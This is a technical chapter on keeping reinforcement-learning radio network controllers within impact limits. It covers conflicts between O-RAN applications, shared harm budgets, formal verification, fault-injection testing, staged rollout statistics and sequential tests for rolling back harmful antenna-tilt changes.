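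## Keeping limits when several controllers share a network

A network can exceed an impact limit even when every controller on it stays within its own. Suppose the operator of the 36 cells adds a second RL controller, which adjusts transmit power, and lets each controller raise a cell's dropped-call rate by up to 0.06 percentage points. Either one alone can take a cell from 0.50% to 0.56%. Together they can take it to

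0.50 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.62%,

which is above the 0.60% limit.

This sum leaves out the possibility that the two effects reinforce each other. Suppose a steeper tilt and a power cut each weaken the signal at the edge of a cell by 3 decibels, and a phone there can lose 5 decibels before its call drops. The call survives either change alone but not both, so testing each controller separately would not reveal the problem.

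Checking every change against the absolute limit doesn't solve the problem either. If both shields check in the same minute, each predicts 0.56% and approves its change, because neither forecast includes the other change. Even if the power controller acts an hour later, its shield can't rely on the latest count to show the effect of the new tilt, because a rise of 0.06 points adds only about one dropped call an hour. The shield therefore needs a record of the other controller's changes and their predicted effects.

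### O-RAN and its applications

Most research on such conflicts concerns Open RAN, in which operators combine radio equipment and software from different suppliers. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, writes the specifications, which include two platforms for control applications, called RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs). The near-real-time RIC runs xApps, which adjust base stations in loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and the non-real-time RIC runs rApps, which handle slower decisions. The hourly tilt controller would be an rApp, while a power controller could be either. An operator can buy the two controllers from different companies that have never tested them together.

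Commands from xApps pass through the near-real-time RIC before they reach the base station, so software in the RIC can check them. That software may miss a tilt change from an rApp, because the change can reach the antenna by another route. An operator that uses both xApps and rApps needs a check that covers both routes.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN specifications distinguish three types of conflict:

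| Type | What the applications do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Change the same setting | One application raises a cell's power to improve coverage while another lowers it to save energy |
| Indirect | Change different settings that affect the same KPI | One application changes tilt and another changes power, and both affect dropped calls |
| Implicit | Pursue different KPIs through different settings, with no visible link | One application changes a cell's bandwidth, which alters the capacity that another has to divide between slices |

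The bandwidth example comes from *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025). *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) criticises the official definitions as unclear, especially on the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts. In practice, the difference depends on what the operator already knows. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) builds on a system that keeps a database of which settings affect which KPIs. That system classes a conflict as indirect if the database contains the link and as implicit if it doesn't, so an implicit conflict becomes indirect once an engineer records the link.

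The type of conflict determines how early software can find it. Software can find a direct conflict before anything changes by comparing commands for the same setting. For indirect conflicts, *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) describes a method that groups related settings and compares each new command with those already allowed in its group. An implicit conflict usually becomes visible only after a KPI has worsened.

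Testing can reveal some conflicts before applications are installed. According to *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), a framework called PACIFISTA profiles applications in a test environment, estimates how severely they would conflict, and decides which may run together. It doesn't choose between individual commands on a running network, and blocking an application also means losing any benefits it would have brought.

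### Priority rules and locks

The simplest way to resolve a conflict is to let one application always win. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested this over the air, with one indoor base station and three phones. Two xApps set how much radio capacity each of two slices received. One favoured slice A according to its share of the phones, and the other split capacity equally. With one phone on each slice, both gave slice A 50%. When a second phone joined slice A, the first xApp's formula gave it

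(2/3 + 1/2) / 2 = 58%,

while the other xApp still gave it 50%. Each xApp recalculated every ten seconds, so they kept overwriting each other.

Over ten runs without conflict mitigation, the standard deviation of download speed averaged 2.96 megabits per second. In ten runs where the software rejected the second xApp's conflicting commands, it averaged 0.65, a reduction of 78%. Average speed rose from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second, but it varied so much between runs that this difference may be due to chance. The test shows that a priority rule stops two applications from overwriting each other, but it does so by rejecting one application's conflicting commands. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) later covered all three types of conflict over the air with five phones, but it dealt only with detecting conflicts, not resolving them.

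When controllers conflict, it matters which one wins. In *ACCoRD*, Adamczyk and Kliks (2026) simulated eight base stations with two xApps. One set how much stronger a neighbouring cell's signal must be, and for how long, before a phone moves to it. The other shifted phones between cells to balance the load. The researchers compared priority rules with an RL program that resolved conflicts. It could accept a conflicting command, move the setting one step up or down, or reject the command and lock out the xApp for ten seconds. They scored each run by adding 0.40 for every lost connection or blocked call and 0.05 for every phone that bounced back to its previous cell.

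| Average penalty (lower is better) | 57 phones | 76 phones | 100 phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 303 | 424 | 583 |
| Priority to load balancing | 330 | 449 | 603 |
| Priority to handover settings | 292 | 413 | 569 |
| Learned resolver | 298 | 403 | 550 |

At every load, giving priority to load balancing was worse than no mitigation. The learned resolver did best at the two higher loads, but it reduced the penalty by only 5% to 6% compared with no mitigation. In a run that Adamczyk and Kliks examined closely, it rejected every conflicting command in nearly 64% of conflicts, so much of its benefit may have come from leaving the network unchanged. The resolver is also another learning program that the operator has to limit.

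Neither priority nor a short lock enforces an impact limit. The command with priority can still do too much harm, and a lock only delays the next change. If the tilt controller adds 0.06 percentage points at 09:00 and the power controller adds 0.06 at 10:00, the cell reaches 0.62%. The lock also has to cover both tilt and power, in the cell and its neighbours, because the power controller can still make changes if only tilt is locked.

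### Deciding whether to intervene

Some conflicts do no harm and others end by themselves, so Wadud and colleagues let software tolerate a conflict, defer the decision or intervene. In their example, one xApp requests more transmit power for coverage while another requests less to save energy. The software predicts the weakest signal in the cell, with a margin of 3.36 decibels either way, which covered 95% of past errors. With a minimum of −95 dBm (a measure of signal strength), it tolerates the conflict if the prediction is at least −91.64 dBm and intervenes if it is below −98.36 dBm. In between, it withholds the power cut for up to two half-second cycles. When it intervenes, it allows the largest cut that keeps the low end of the predicted range at or above the minimum.

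In a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 phones, the signal was below the minimum in 92.8% of decisions without mitigation, 78.5% with fixed priority and 58.2% with the new method. Throughput rose from 68.4 megabits per second without mitigation to 76.8 with fixed priority and 80.2 with the new method. The new method's advantage over fixed priority is hard to explain, because fixed priority already approved the coverage xApp's increases and blocked the conflicting cuts. Even with the new method, the signal was too weak in more than half of decisions, so resolving the conflict was far from enough to meet the limit.

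The reported 30% reduction in interventions also depends on leaving out deferrals, in which the software holds back a command. In one run with 400 conflicts, the software intervened in 280, deferred 101 and tolerated 19. If deferrals count as interventions, the reduction is under 5%. None of the tolerated conflicts led to a signal below the minimum, but the software tolerated very few.

*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, weighs the cost of intervening against the expected benefit. In simulations with four xApps, the software deferred 66.8% of conflicts, intervened in 19.8% and tolerated 13.4%. Its net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of always intervening. If only the 19.8% count as interventions, its total net benefit was about 77% of what always intervening would achieve (0.198 × 3.9).

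### Negotiation and joint training

Negotiation is meant to find a setting that every application can accept. One method searches for values that meet each application's service target, and another uses bargaining theory to find a compromise. Adamczyk and Kliks object that the first method is impractical with several suppliers because it needs information that xApps do not normally provide. Negotiation can also produce a value that suits two applications but harms a neighbouring cell that neither measures.

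Joint training avoids some conflicts because the tilt policy learns how the power policy responds. Developers can also combine several policies into one. The operator could then apply a single limit to the combined change, but it would have to retrain the whole policy whenever it replaced one part. Suppliers would also have to share models or a training environment. 3GPP's TS 28.105 recommends that a training system be able to train a group of models jointly. ETSI's text presents this as a capability for models that work together on one task, such as when one model's output feeds another, and the recommendation was not written for competing controllers.

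### A shared budget for harm

A shared budget directly limits the controllers' combined effect. In each of the 36 cells, the limit is 0.10 percentage points above the normal dropped-call rate, and all controllers that affect the cell share that margin. The simplest version gives the tilt and power controllers 0.05 points each. This keeps the total within the limit, but it can block harmless combinations. If a tilt change needs 0.06 points and the power controller needs only 0.02, the fixed split blocks the tilt change even though the total is 0.08.

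A common ledger, kept outside both controllers, is more flexible:

1. Before a change, the shield predicts the largest likely rise in dropped calls for every cell the change may affect.
2. The ledger reserves that amount in each of those cells, or refuses the change if any of them has too little left.
3. The reservation lasts as long as the change does.

If the tilt controller has reserved 0.06 points of a cell's 0.10-point budget, the ledger rejects a power change that needs 0.06 but accepts one that needs 0.03. The ledger must process requests one at a time, or two controllers could reserve the same remaining 0.04 points. A power controller that acts every minute could also use up the budget before the hourly tilt controller acts. The operator can prevent this by setting aside, say, 0.03 points for each controller and letting them share the other 0.04.

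Adding up worst cases is cautious. Suppose each change has a predicted effect of 0.02 points with a standard error of 0.02. Each upper bound is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.053, and the two sum to 0.106, so the ledger refuses the second change. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is only 0.028, and its upper bound is

0.04 + 1.645 × 0.028 = 0.086,

which fits. The errors may not be independent, though, since both models may rely on the same faulty map. Neither calculation covers effects that reinforce each other. For those, the operator has to simulate both changes together.

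The operator can divide an accepted probability of a breach in the same way. If it accepts 5% overall, for example, it can allow each of two controllers 2.5%. Wadud and colleagues add up error tolerances this way for several KPIs, but not for several controllers. The methods in the conflict studies described here mostly choose between commands and do not divide up a permitted amount of harm, so the studies provide no measured results for a budget like this one.

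### What 3GPP participants proposed

In *Rel-19 pCR TR 28.858 add use cases, requirements for conflict management*, 3GPP members Huawei, Nokia and ZTE (2024) considered several RL controllers training on the same network at once. They warned that the effects of two controllers' actions would be difficult to tell apart, so the trained policies could perform worse or training might never converge. In their example, one controller balances load and the other improves handovers, and both adjust the same handover offset. The companies wanted the training system to report such conflicts and the operator to be able to specify in advance how to resolve them.

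A month later, Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia proposed that a training process suspend itself when it detects a conflict. They considered recording the conflict in either the live record of the training process or the report on its results, and preferred the live record because the operator could then act during training.

In August 2025, Huawei submitted two requests to change TS 28.105. *InputToDraftCR TS 28.105 for Add use case, requirements for training conflict management* (2025) added a requirement to notify the operator. *Input to DraftCR TS 28.105 for add solutions of training conflict management* (2025) added a conflictInformation field, which contained an identifier shared by the conflicting processes and, optionally, a time interval and a suggested resolution. The operator could then suspend or cancel one of the processes, but neither request made training stop automatically.

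None of this appears in version 19.3.0, which ETSI published that October. An operator can still prioritize, suspend or cancel each training process, but must detect conflicts itself. The priority sets the order in which training processes run and does not determine which controller's antenna setting is applied. The omission may be because Release 19, according to the note, does not support online RL, and these conflicts arise when controllers train on a live network.

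The proposed field would have left two gaps in any case. A training system can report conflicts only between processes it knows about, so it could miss a conflict between tilt and power controllers from different suppliers. It would also report nothing once both controllers had finished training, even though they could still push a cell to 0.62%.

### Finding which controller caused the harm

When two controllers learn at once, each one's exploration adds noise to the other's data. If the noise is random, it does little harm in the 36-cell example. One cell's hourly dropped-call rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.158 points. A power change that adds 0.06 points in a randomly chosen half of the hours raises this only to 0.161.

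The damage is greater when both controllers react to the same conditions. Suppose the power controller makes that change in 80% of the hours when the tilt controller acts and in 20% of the others, because both respond to evening traffic. A tilt change that really adds 0.06 points then appears to add

0.06 + (0.80 − 0.20) × 0.06 = 0.096.

The same confounding affects models learned from past changes. If the controllers always act together, no analysis can separate the two effects, even if the tilt controller's records include the power changes.

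Old records also become misleading as the other controller learns. A tilt of 6 degrees may be safe at full power but leave gaps in coverage after the power policy has learned to save energy. Adamczyk and Kliks chose a training method that limits the size of each policy update, partly because several uncoordinated xApps make the environment unstable. Smaller updates make learning steadier, but they do not make it possible to tell which application caused a result.

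Attributing a breach to the wrong change can make it worse. Suppose a reduction in transmit power adds 0.15 points to a cell's dropped-call rate, and the tilt controller then tilts the antenna up, which lowers the rate by 0.03 points to 0.62%. If the operator undoes the latest change, the rate rises to 0.65%, and the tilt controller may learn to avoid a step that helped. Where two changes reinforce each other, as with the phone that stays connected after either one alone, neither is solely responsible, and undoing either may be enough.

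Researchers are working on automatic attribution. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* describes a method that uses a graph of applications and settings to predict which xApp is the root cause of a conflict. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* applies causal analysis. Such methods still need data in which the controllers sometimes act separately.

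The operator can create those data by dividing the 36 cells into four groups of nine and allowing tilt changes in one, power changes in another, both in the third and neither in the fourth. Each group should consist of adjacent cells, because changes also affect neighbours. Swapping the groups' roles daily would reduce the influence of differences between the cells. Comparing the groups would show each controller's separate effect and whether the two reinforce each other.

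To investigate an individual breach, the operator needs one log of every change by every controller, with the time, cell, and old and new values. If the harm is serious and the cause unclear, restoring tilt and power together to a combination that the cell has already run safely is safer than restoring only the tilt, which could pair an approved angle with an untested power level for that angle.

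## Testing the limits and widening them in stages

Before a controller changes live cells, the operator needs to test separately whether its policy behaves well and whether the guardrails work when it doesn't. A trial in which the tilt controller never proposes 11 degrees doesn't show whether the shield would block that setting. If the shield blocks every bad proposal, the number of dropped calls looks healthy even when the policy is poor.

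### Proving how a policy behaves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check every situation in a chosen region, whereas ordinary tests cover only the situations somebody tries. An engineer writes a property, which is a range of inputs and the acceptable outputs for that range. For the tilt policy, which has four inputs between 0 and 1, one property could be that the policy never tilts the antenna further down when the coverage risk is at least 0.8 and the capacity and quality risks are at most 0.2.

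A program called a verifier then searches the region for an input that breaks the property. If it proves there is none, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the region. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample an engineer can examine, such as a coverage risk of 0.83 with a tilt of 0.3. If it runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

This kind of proof covers only the actions the policy chooses, not their effects on the network. For example, the tilt policy could satisfy the property by leaving the antenna where it is, even if the antenna needed to tilt up and the cell drops 2% of its calls as a result.

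Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, were early to apply verification to network controllers. The systems they checked included Aurora, an RL program that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. They found one case in which Aurora kept lowering its rate to the minimum although the network had almost no delay and no losses, and another in which it held its rate steady despite heavy packet loss. The verifier could not handle the original Aurora, so they replaced the mathematical functions in its neurons with simpler ones and retrained it. The results apply to that variant.

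Large networks are hard to verify because each simplified neuron is either on or off, so a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Aurora has only 48 neurons, but they allow about 280 trillion combinations. Verifiers rule out most combinations in large groups, and most checks on Aurora took seconds, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Long horizons make this worse because each action changes the next input. A check over t decisions therefore has to join t copies of the neural network, with up to 2^(tn) combinations. For one of Aurora's properties, the verifier used by Eliyahu and colleagues took seconds to check up to three decisions, minutes for four to six and hours for seven or eight. It had not finished checking nine after 24 hours. Eight hourly decisions by the tilt controller would cover a night but not a full day, and a proof for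 eight decisions does not rule out a failure at the ninth.

A check that covers several decisions also needs a description of how the network may respond to each action. Engineers can deliberately include some responses that can't happen, as long as the description covers all those that can. A proof is then still valid, but a counterexample may describe behavior that can't occur in practice.

More recent work checks larger regions for a single decision. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, compare a policy's choices in two nearly identical states. Their robustness property is

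|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d for every state x and every small change s,

where π is the chosen action and d is the largest acceptable difference. The software lists every pair of actions that would break the property and asks a verifier whether any state can produce that pair. For the tilt policy, with a tolerance of one step, there are only two such pairs: −1 changing to +1, and the reverse.

They tested CMARS, a controller that divides radio capacity between network slices using 19 inputs. In one counterexample, a change of 0.001 in inputs that run from 0 to 1 raised a slice's allocation from 3 units to 29, although the slice had hardly any traffic. Random testing could easily miss this, because a grid with 101 values for each of the 19 inputs would have about 10³⁸ points.

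The verifiers had ten minutes for each pair, and they left more pairs unresolved as the region approached the full range of inputs. Smaller neural networks were easier to check. In tests on Pensieve, a video-streaming controller, the verifiers left about 45% fewer pairs unresolved for a version that had about a quarter of the parameters and earned nearly the same reward. An operator that wants proofs can therefore ask its supplier for a smaller policy. Zangooei and colleagues also found that further training broke some properties they had already proved. If the tilt controller keeps learning, each new version of its policy needs a new check.

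### Using proofs during training

A pass-or-fail result from a verifier gives a training program little to learn from. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how close a policy was to passing and added the result to its reward. They built their system on Orca, an RL congestion controller that takes the congestion window chosen by an established program, TCP Cubic, and multiplies it by a factor between ¼ and 4.

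Their verifier calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2x − y lies between 0.1 and 0.7. Repeating this through every layer of the neural network gives a range that contains all of its possible outputs. The range may be too wide, because the method computes x − x as anything from −0.2 to 0.2, although it is always 0. A policy that always satisfies the property can therefore still fail the check.

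One property required the controller not to shrink its window when recent delays had been short. If the calculated change in the window ran from −2 to +8 packets, 80% of the range would be acceptable and the verifier's score would be 0.8. The training reward was

0.75 × (ordinary reward) + 0.25 × (verifier's score).

In an emulator with 22 patterns of changing bandwidth, the new controller had a full certificate for this property in 62% to 71% of time steps, which was 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's share. A second property requires that noise of up to 5% in the measured delay change the window by no more than 1%. The new controller had a full certificate for it in 44% to 70% of time steps, while Orca's share stayed below 5%. The version trained on delays also had a lower 95th-percentile queueing delay than Orca, by 7% to 38% with small buffers and 29% to 78% with large ones.

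Between 29% and 56% of the steps still had no full certificate. The certificates cover only a range of delays, with every other input held at its measured value. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training steers the policy toward the properties but does not guarantee them, as expected with a fixed weight in the reward. *Canopy*, a later version of the paper, continues the approach. An operator could use such certificates to compare two suppliers' policies, but would still need a shield.

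### Searching for avoidable failures

For controllers that verifiers cannot handle, an operator can search for bad cases instead. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, present a system called REGUARD that looks for conditions in which a controller does badly although a good result was possible. It measures this as regret:

R(e) = J(best alternative, e) − J(controller, e),

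where e is a sequence of network conditions and J is the total reward. Suppose a neighbouring site fails and the tilt controller drops 2.0% of calls, while the existing rules would have dropped 0.7%. The regret is 1.3 points. In a storm where both drop 3%, it is zero. Without this comparison, a search would mostly turn up storms.

REGUARD trains a second RL program to choose the network conditions and rewards it for finding high regret. For Sage, a congestion controller, REGUARD measures regret against the best of three established programs that run under the same conditions in separate emulators. In one scenario, Sage achieved 94% less throughput than one of these programs. Across Sage, Pensieve and a load balancer called Park, the search found conditions in which performance was 43% to 64% worse than it could have been.

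Any failure the search finds is real, at least in the emulator, so the worst case is at least that bad. Hè and colleagues prove that the regret found is also close to the maximum if the search is nearly optimal and the alternatives are nearly as good as possible. An operator can't easily confirm either condition, so a search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than a proof.

REGUARD then turns the failures into simple rules that correct the controller while it runs. Park, for example, sent 76.3% of jobs to one slow server in the difficult scenarios, although at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time. The rules detect this situation and make the fast server available again. In the first round, the rules reduced regret in the difficult scenarios by 85% for Pensieve and 80% for Sage. The printed figures for Park give 73%, below the 79% to 85% that the abstract reports for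 all three.

Retraining worked less well than the rules. After training on all the difficult scenarios, Sage fell 13.6% short of the best alternative in ordinary conditions, compared with 0.9% before retraining and 0.6% with the rules. All of these tests ran in simulators or emulators.

For the 36 cells, a search could vary traffic, site failures and starting tilts in a digital twin. The operator should keep a separate list of scenarios in which every program breaks the 0.60% limit. These scenarios have low regret, but customers still lose calls in them, so engineers need a plan for them. Any corrective rules should act before the shield, so that the shield also checks the corrected action.

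### Testing the guardrails with injected faults

To find out whether the guardrails work, the operator has to cause faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. Testers replace the controller with a program that sends forbidden or faulty requests, or they break something the guardrails depend on, and then record what gets through.

The fixed limits are simple enough to test almost completely. One cell has 11 possible current tilts, 11 possible approved tilts, three possible actions, zero to four changes already made that hour, and a minimum wait that has or has not passed. This gives 11 × 11 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 3,630 cases, which a computer can check in seconds against a table of correct answers. Testers should include cases the limits are supposed to prevent, such as an antenna at 9 degrees with an approved tilt of 4, because an engineer may have moved the antenna by hand.

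Other faults involve timing, data and equipment:

| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A request for 11 degrees, a three-degree step or a restart | Refuse it and log it |
| Two requests at the same instant, with one change left in the hour | Accept only one |
| Measurements that are missing or more than an hour old | Block changes to the cell |
| A dropped-call rate that stays at exactly 0.50% for hours | Treat the data as faulty and raise an alarm |
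| A prediction model that always forecasts 0.50% | Keep the range, net and rate limits in force |
| A log that the shield cannot read after a restart | Assume that the hourly limit has been reached |
| A controller that crashes just after a change | Restore the approved tilt when the timer expires |
| An antenna that reports a successful rollback but has not moved | Detect the mismatch and call an engineer |

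The frozen measurement is easy to miss because 0.50% is a normal value. Detecting the failed rollback requires an independent check of the antenna's position, or at least of the signal around it, because the antenna's own report has failed.

Testers should test each layer with the others switched off. If the mask removes every request for 11 degrees, the shield never receives one, and the test doesn't show whether the shield would block it. Testers should also record how long each alarm takes to reach a person and the antenna's final tilt. A thousand different requests are more informative than one request repeated a thousand times, because software usually handles the same request in the same way.

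Most of this testing belongs in a laboratory, but a live system may be configured differently. The operator can test the live system safely by tightening a limit first. For example, engineers can temporarily restrict one cell's antenna tilt to exactly 4 degrees and then request 5. If the shield fails, the antenna moves to a tilt that is normally acceptable, so the engineers find the fault with almost no effect on customers.

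### From simulation to live cells

3GPP's TS 28.105 puts several steps between training and live use. One is testing, which a conforming system must offer. The model processes test data, and the system reports the outputs and scores such as accuracy. Such a test can show that the tilt policy would choose +1 in a recorded situation, but not how +1 would have affected the network.

The next stage is emulation, in which the model runs in an environment that imitates the live network. The operator can choose the environment, its scope and how long the run lasts. ETSI's reason for this stage is that training conditions differ from those in the live network, so even a tested model may harm it. But emulation is optional, and the requirements for it are recommendations.

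The specification also allows a supplier's system to load a new model without a specific request. The operator can set a policy for this, such as a minimum test score or permitted hours. The operator should use that policy to prevent a retrained version from going straight to all 36 cells just because an earlier version had qualified to run there.

The operator can run the controller in shadow mode between emulation and live control. In this mode, the controller receives live data and proposes actions, but nobody carries them out. Two weeks of shadow mode on 36 cells produce 12,096 proposals. Engineers can count how many the shield would block, look for erratic choices and confirm that data arrive on time. They can also compare the prediction model's forecasts for "no change" with what happened.

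Shadow mode can't show the results of changes that nobody made. The controller's proposals also have no effect on the state it sees next. Suppose an antenna is at 4 degrees and the controller proposes adding 1 degree. The antenna stays at 4, so the controller repeats the proposal every hour, making it 24 times in a day. Engineers can't tell whether it would have stopped at 5 degrees or continued to 10. A digital twin can show this approximately by applying the proposals to a simulated antenna.

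For live use, TS 28.105 provides ordered activation scopes, which let the operator list parts of the network, such as groups of cells, in the order in which the controller should become active. The operator also needs a criterion for each step, because the list does not specify when to move from one group to the next.

### How many quiet hours are enough

Suppose the operator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one cell-hour in 1,000 contains a breach. If the true rate were one in 1,000 and cell-hours were independent, the chance of seeing no breach in n of them would be 0.999ⁿ. This has to be at most 5%:

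n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,995 (rounded up).

Ruling out a breach rate of p takes roughly 3/p cell-hours without a breach. If one breach occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,740 cell-hours, including the one with the breach.

Collecting 2,995 cell-hours takes three and a half days with all 36 cells and just over 31 days with four. The claim is also weaker than it looks, because 36 cells produce 864 cell-hours a day, so a rate of one in 1,000 would mean a breach nearly every day. To show that the whole area has less than one breach a month, the operator needs about three months without a breach.

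The calculation treats neighbouring cells as independent, but they aren't. They share weather, crowds and customers, they run the same policy, and a tilt change in one cell affects the next. A common correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cells and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor for 36 cells is

1 + 35 × 0.2 = 8,

and the three and a half days become four weeks. If all the cells always succeeded or failed together, the test would take 125 days. Successive hours are related too, because a bad tilt or a storm can last all day, so even these figures are optimistic.

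A normal cell often drops more than twelve calls in an hour by chance, so a test that counted each of those hours as a breach would never succeed. A breach can instead be defined as 25 or more dropped calls in an hour, which happens by chance only about once in 21,000 hours. A month without such a breach supports a claim about serious harm, but not about the 0.60% limit, which needs longer counting periods.

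The evidence covers only the conditions that occurred. Three thousand quiet hours in March are weak evidence of how the controller will behave during a summer festival, and hours at 3 to 5 degrees are weak evidence of how it will behave at 6. The operator should therefore restart the count when widening the range or installing a new policy. If the controller learns continuously, its policy at the end of the month differs from the one that produced the first week's results. The operator can avoid this by freezing the policy during each stage and retraining it between stages.

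A plan for the 36 cells might look like this:

| Stage | What the controller may do | Minimum length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Change simulated cells | Until all tests are complete | No unexplained counterexample; guardrails pass every fault test |
| Shadow mode | Propose changes in all 36 cells | 2 weeks | Shield would block fewer than 5% of proposals |
| Four separated cells | Move up to 1 degree from the approved tilt | 32 days | No serious breach |
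| Twelve adjacent cells | The same | 4 weeks | No serious breach, including in surrounding cells |
| All 36 cells | The same | 4 weeks | The same |
| All 36 cells | Move up to 2 degrees | 4 weeks | Engineers approve the range for normal use |

The first live cells are far apart because separated cells provide more independent evidence. The next group is adjacent because engineers can only test on neighbouring cells whether several permitted changes together open a coverage gap. Each live stage widens either the area or the range, so engineers know which to suspect if results get worse.

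Before each live stage, engineers should test a rollback on the cells involved and check that no other controller or planned work will change those cells. After a serious breach, the controller goes back at least one stage and the count restarts. The whole plan takes more than four months after simulation, which a supplier may find slow, but a shorter plan would support only a weaker claim.

### Evidence from live trials

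Operators have disclosed more about the benefits of their trials than about the limits they set on the controller. In Malaga, Ericsson and MásMóvil restricted the controller to some of the area's cells and made few rounds of changes. However, the headline gain in download speed doesn't show the permitted tilt range, the threshold for stopping or how many changes engineers reversed.

Even if none of those rounds caused a breach, the strength of the evidence depends on what counts as one observation. Eight rounds in 127 cells make at most 1,016 changes. If these were independent, the operator could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of changes cause a breach. But all the cells in a round changed together under one policy. If each round counts as one observation, the upper limit at the same confidence is 31% of rounds. The actual strength of the evidence is probably somewhere between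 these two cases.

At Swisscom, the main limit was that the controller never explored on the live network, so the trial tested its final settings but not its behaviour while learning. For link adaptation at Optus and BT, the published throughput gains do not show how often a limit or fallback took effect. An operator considering such a product should ask the supplier how many actions were blocked, how many fallbacks and rollbacks occurred, and over how many hours they were counted. A count of zero could mean that the policy is very good or that the guardrails never worked.

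### The Rogers outage and the risk of past success

On 8 July 2022, an upgrade at the Canadian operator Rogers caused an outage that, according to BIV, lasted more than 24 hours and affected more than 12 million customers. Rogers was making the upgrade in stages, without RL, and its software had lowered the upgrade's risk rating because the earlier stages went well.

The official review by Canada's telecoms regulator (CRTC), *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, describes a seven-phase upgrade that Rogers initially rated as high risk. After five phases without problems, a risk assessment algorithm downgraded the sixth to low risk, so staff did not have to examine the change more closely, seek higher-level approval or test it in a laboratory. An audit of the change also missed the error.

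In the sixth phase, staff removed a policy filter from routers that distribute traffic, and a flood of data crashed the routers at the core of the network. MobileSyrup (2024) reports that the core had no overload limit to protect it once the filter was gone. Removing the filter in a laboratory fault-injection test could have revealed that this limit was missing.

Five successful phases justified very little confidence. Even if all the phases had been independent and equally risky, five successes in a row would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%. The phases were not interchangeable either, because the danger came from what this phase changed.

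The same mistake is possible in the tilt controller's plan. After five stages without incident, an automatic rating system might class the step from 1 degree to 2 as routine, although no cell has yet run at the new tilts. The operator should rate each step by what it changes and how far the harm could spread. Past success can justify moving to the next stage, but the required tests and approvals should stay the same until a person decides otherwise.

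## Detecting a breach and rolling back

A controller that has passed every test can still cause harm on a live network. The operator's software has to measure the harm and decide whether it exceeds a limit. If it does, the software has to stop further changes, restore acceptable settings and check that service has recovered. Someone then has to decide whether the controller may resume. For dropped calls, the hardest step is deciding whether the limit has been exceeded, because dropped calls are rare and their number varies by chance.

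### Separating harm from chance

In the 36-cell example, a healthy cell exceeds the 0.60% limit by chance about one hour in five. If software restored the old antenna tilt after every such hour, it would do so about 180 times a day across the 36 cells, even if the controller's changes had caused no harm.

Pooling the cells removes nearly all of these false alarms. Together they normally drop 360 of 72,000 calls an hour, with a standard deviation of 19, so the limit of 432 is 3.8 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would push the total past the limit roughly once a year. But if one cell dropped 80 calls an hour, eight times its usual number, the total would be 430, still within the limit.

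The software can instead test each cell separately over a longer window:

| Window | Normal count | Limit | Chance that a healthy cell exceeds it | False alarms in 36 cells | Extra dropped calls by the end of the window in a cell dropping 40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 12 | 21% | 180 a day | 30 |
| 10 hours | 100 | 120 | 2% | 2 a day | 300 |
| 24 hours | 240 | 288 | 0.1% | 1 every 25 days | 720 |

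Longer windows give fewer false alarms but let serious harm continue for longer. They also don't settle borderline cases, because a cell whose true rate equals the 0.60% limit exceeds it in about half of all windows, whatever their length.

### Tests that allow repeated checks

Checking the count repeatedly before a long window ends produces too many false alarms if each check uses an ordinary statistical test. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 24 independent tests have a 21% chance of at least one. Tests on a growing count share data, so the risk rises more slowly, but it still rises with every check.

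Netflix gives a new version of its software to a random group of users and compares them with a group that keeps the old version. Its developers kept repeating statistical tests that were valid only if run once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes replacing these with sequential tests, which keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level however often anyone checks. A sequential test detected a fall in successful video starts after 11 seconds in one case, and longer start times after 65 seconds in another. The earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

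A cell produces far less data than Netflix, but a simple sequential test still works for dropped calls. When the controller makes a change, the software sets a score S to zero. Every 15 minutes it updates the score:

S ← S + x·ln 2 − m,

where x is the number of calls the cell has just dropped and m is the number expected at its normal rate, or 2.5 in the example. The quantity e^S measures how much better a doubled rate explains the counts than the normal rate does. According to a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that e^S ever reaches a value K in a healthy cell is at most 1/K.

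One change can affect a cell and its six neighbours, so the software keeps seven scores for it. The operator can set two thresholds:

- **Warning:** S = 4.9, where e^S is about 140. The chance of a false warning in any of the seven cells is at most 5% per change.
- **Rollback:** S = 8.9, where e^S is about 7,000. The chance of an unnecessary rollback is at most 0.1% per change.

With 96 changes a day, there would be at most about five false warnings a day and one unnecessary rollback every ten days, on average.

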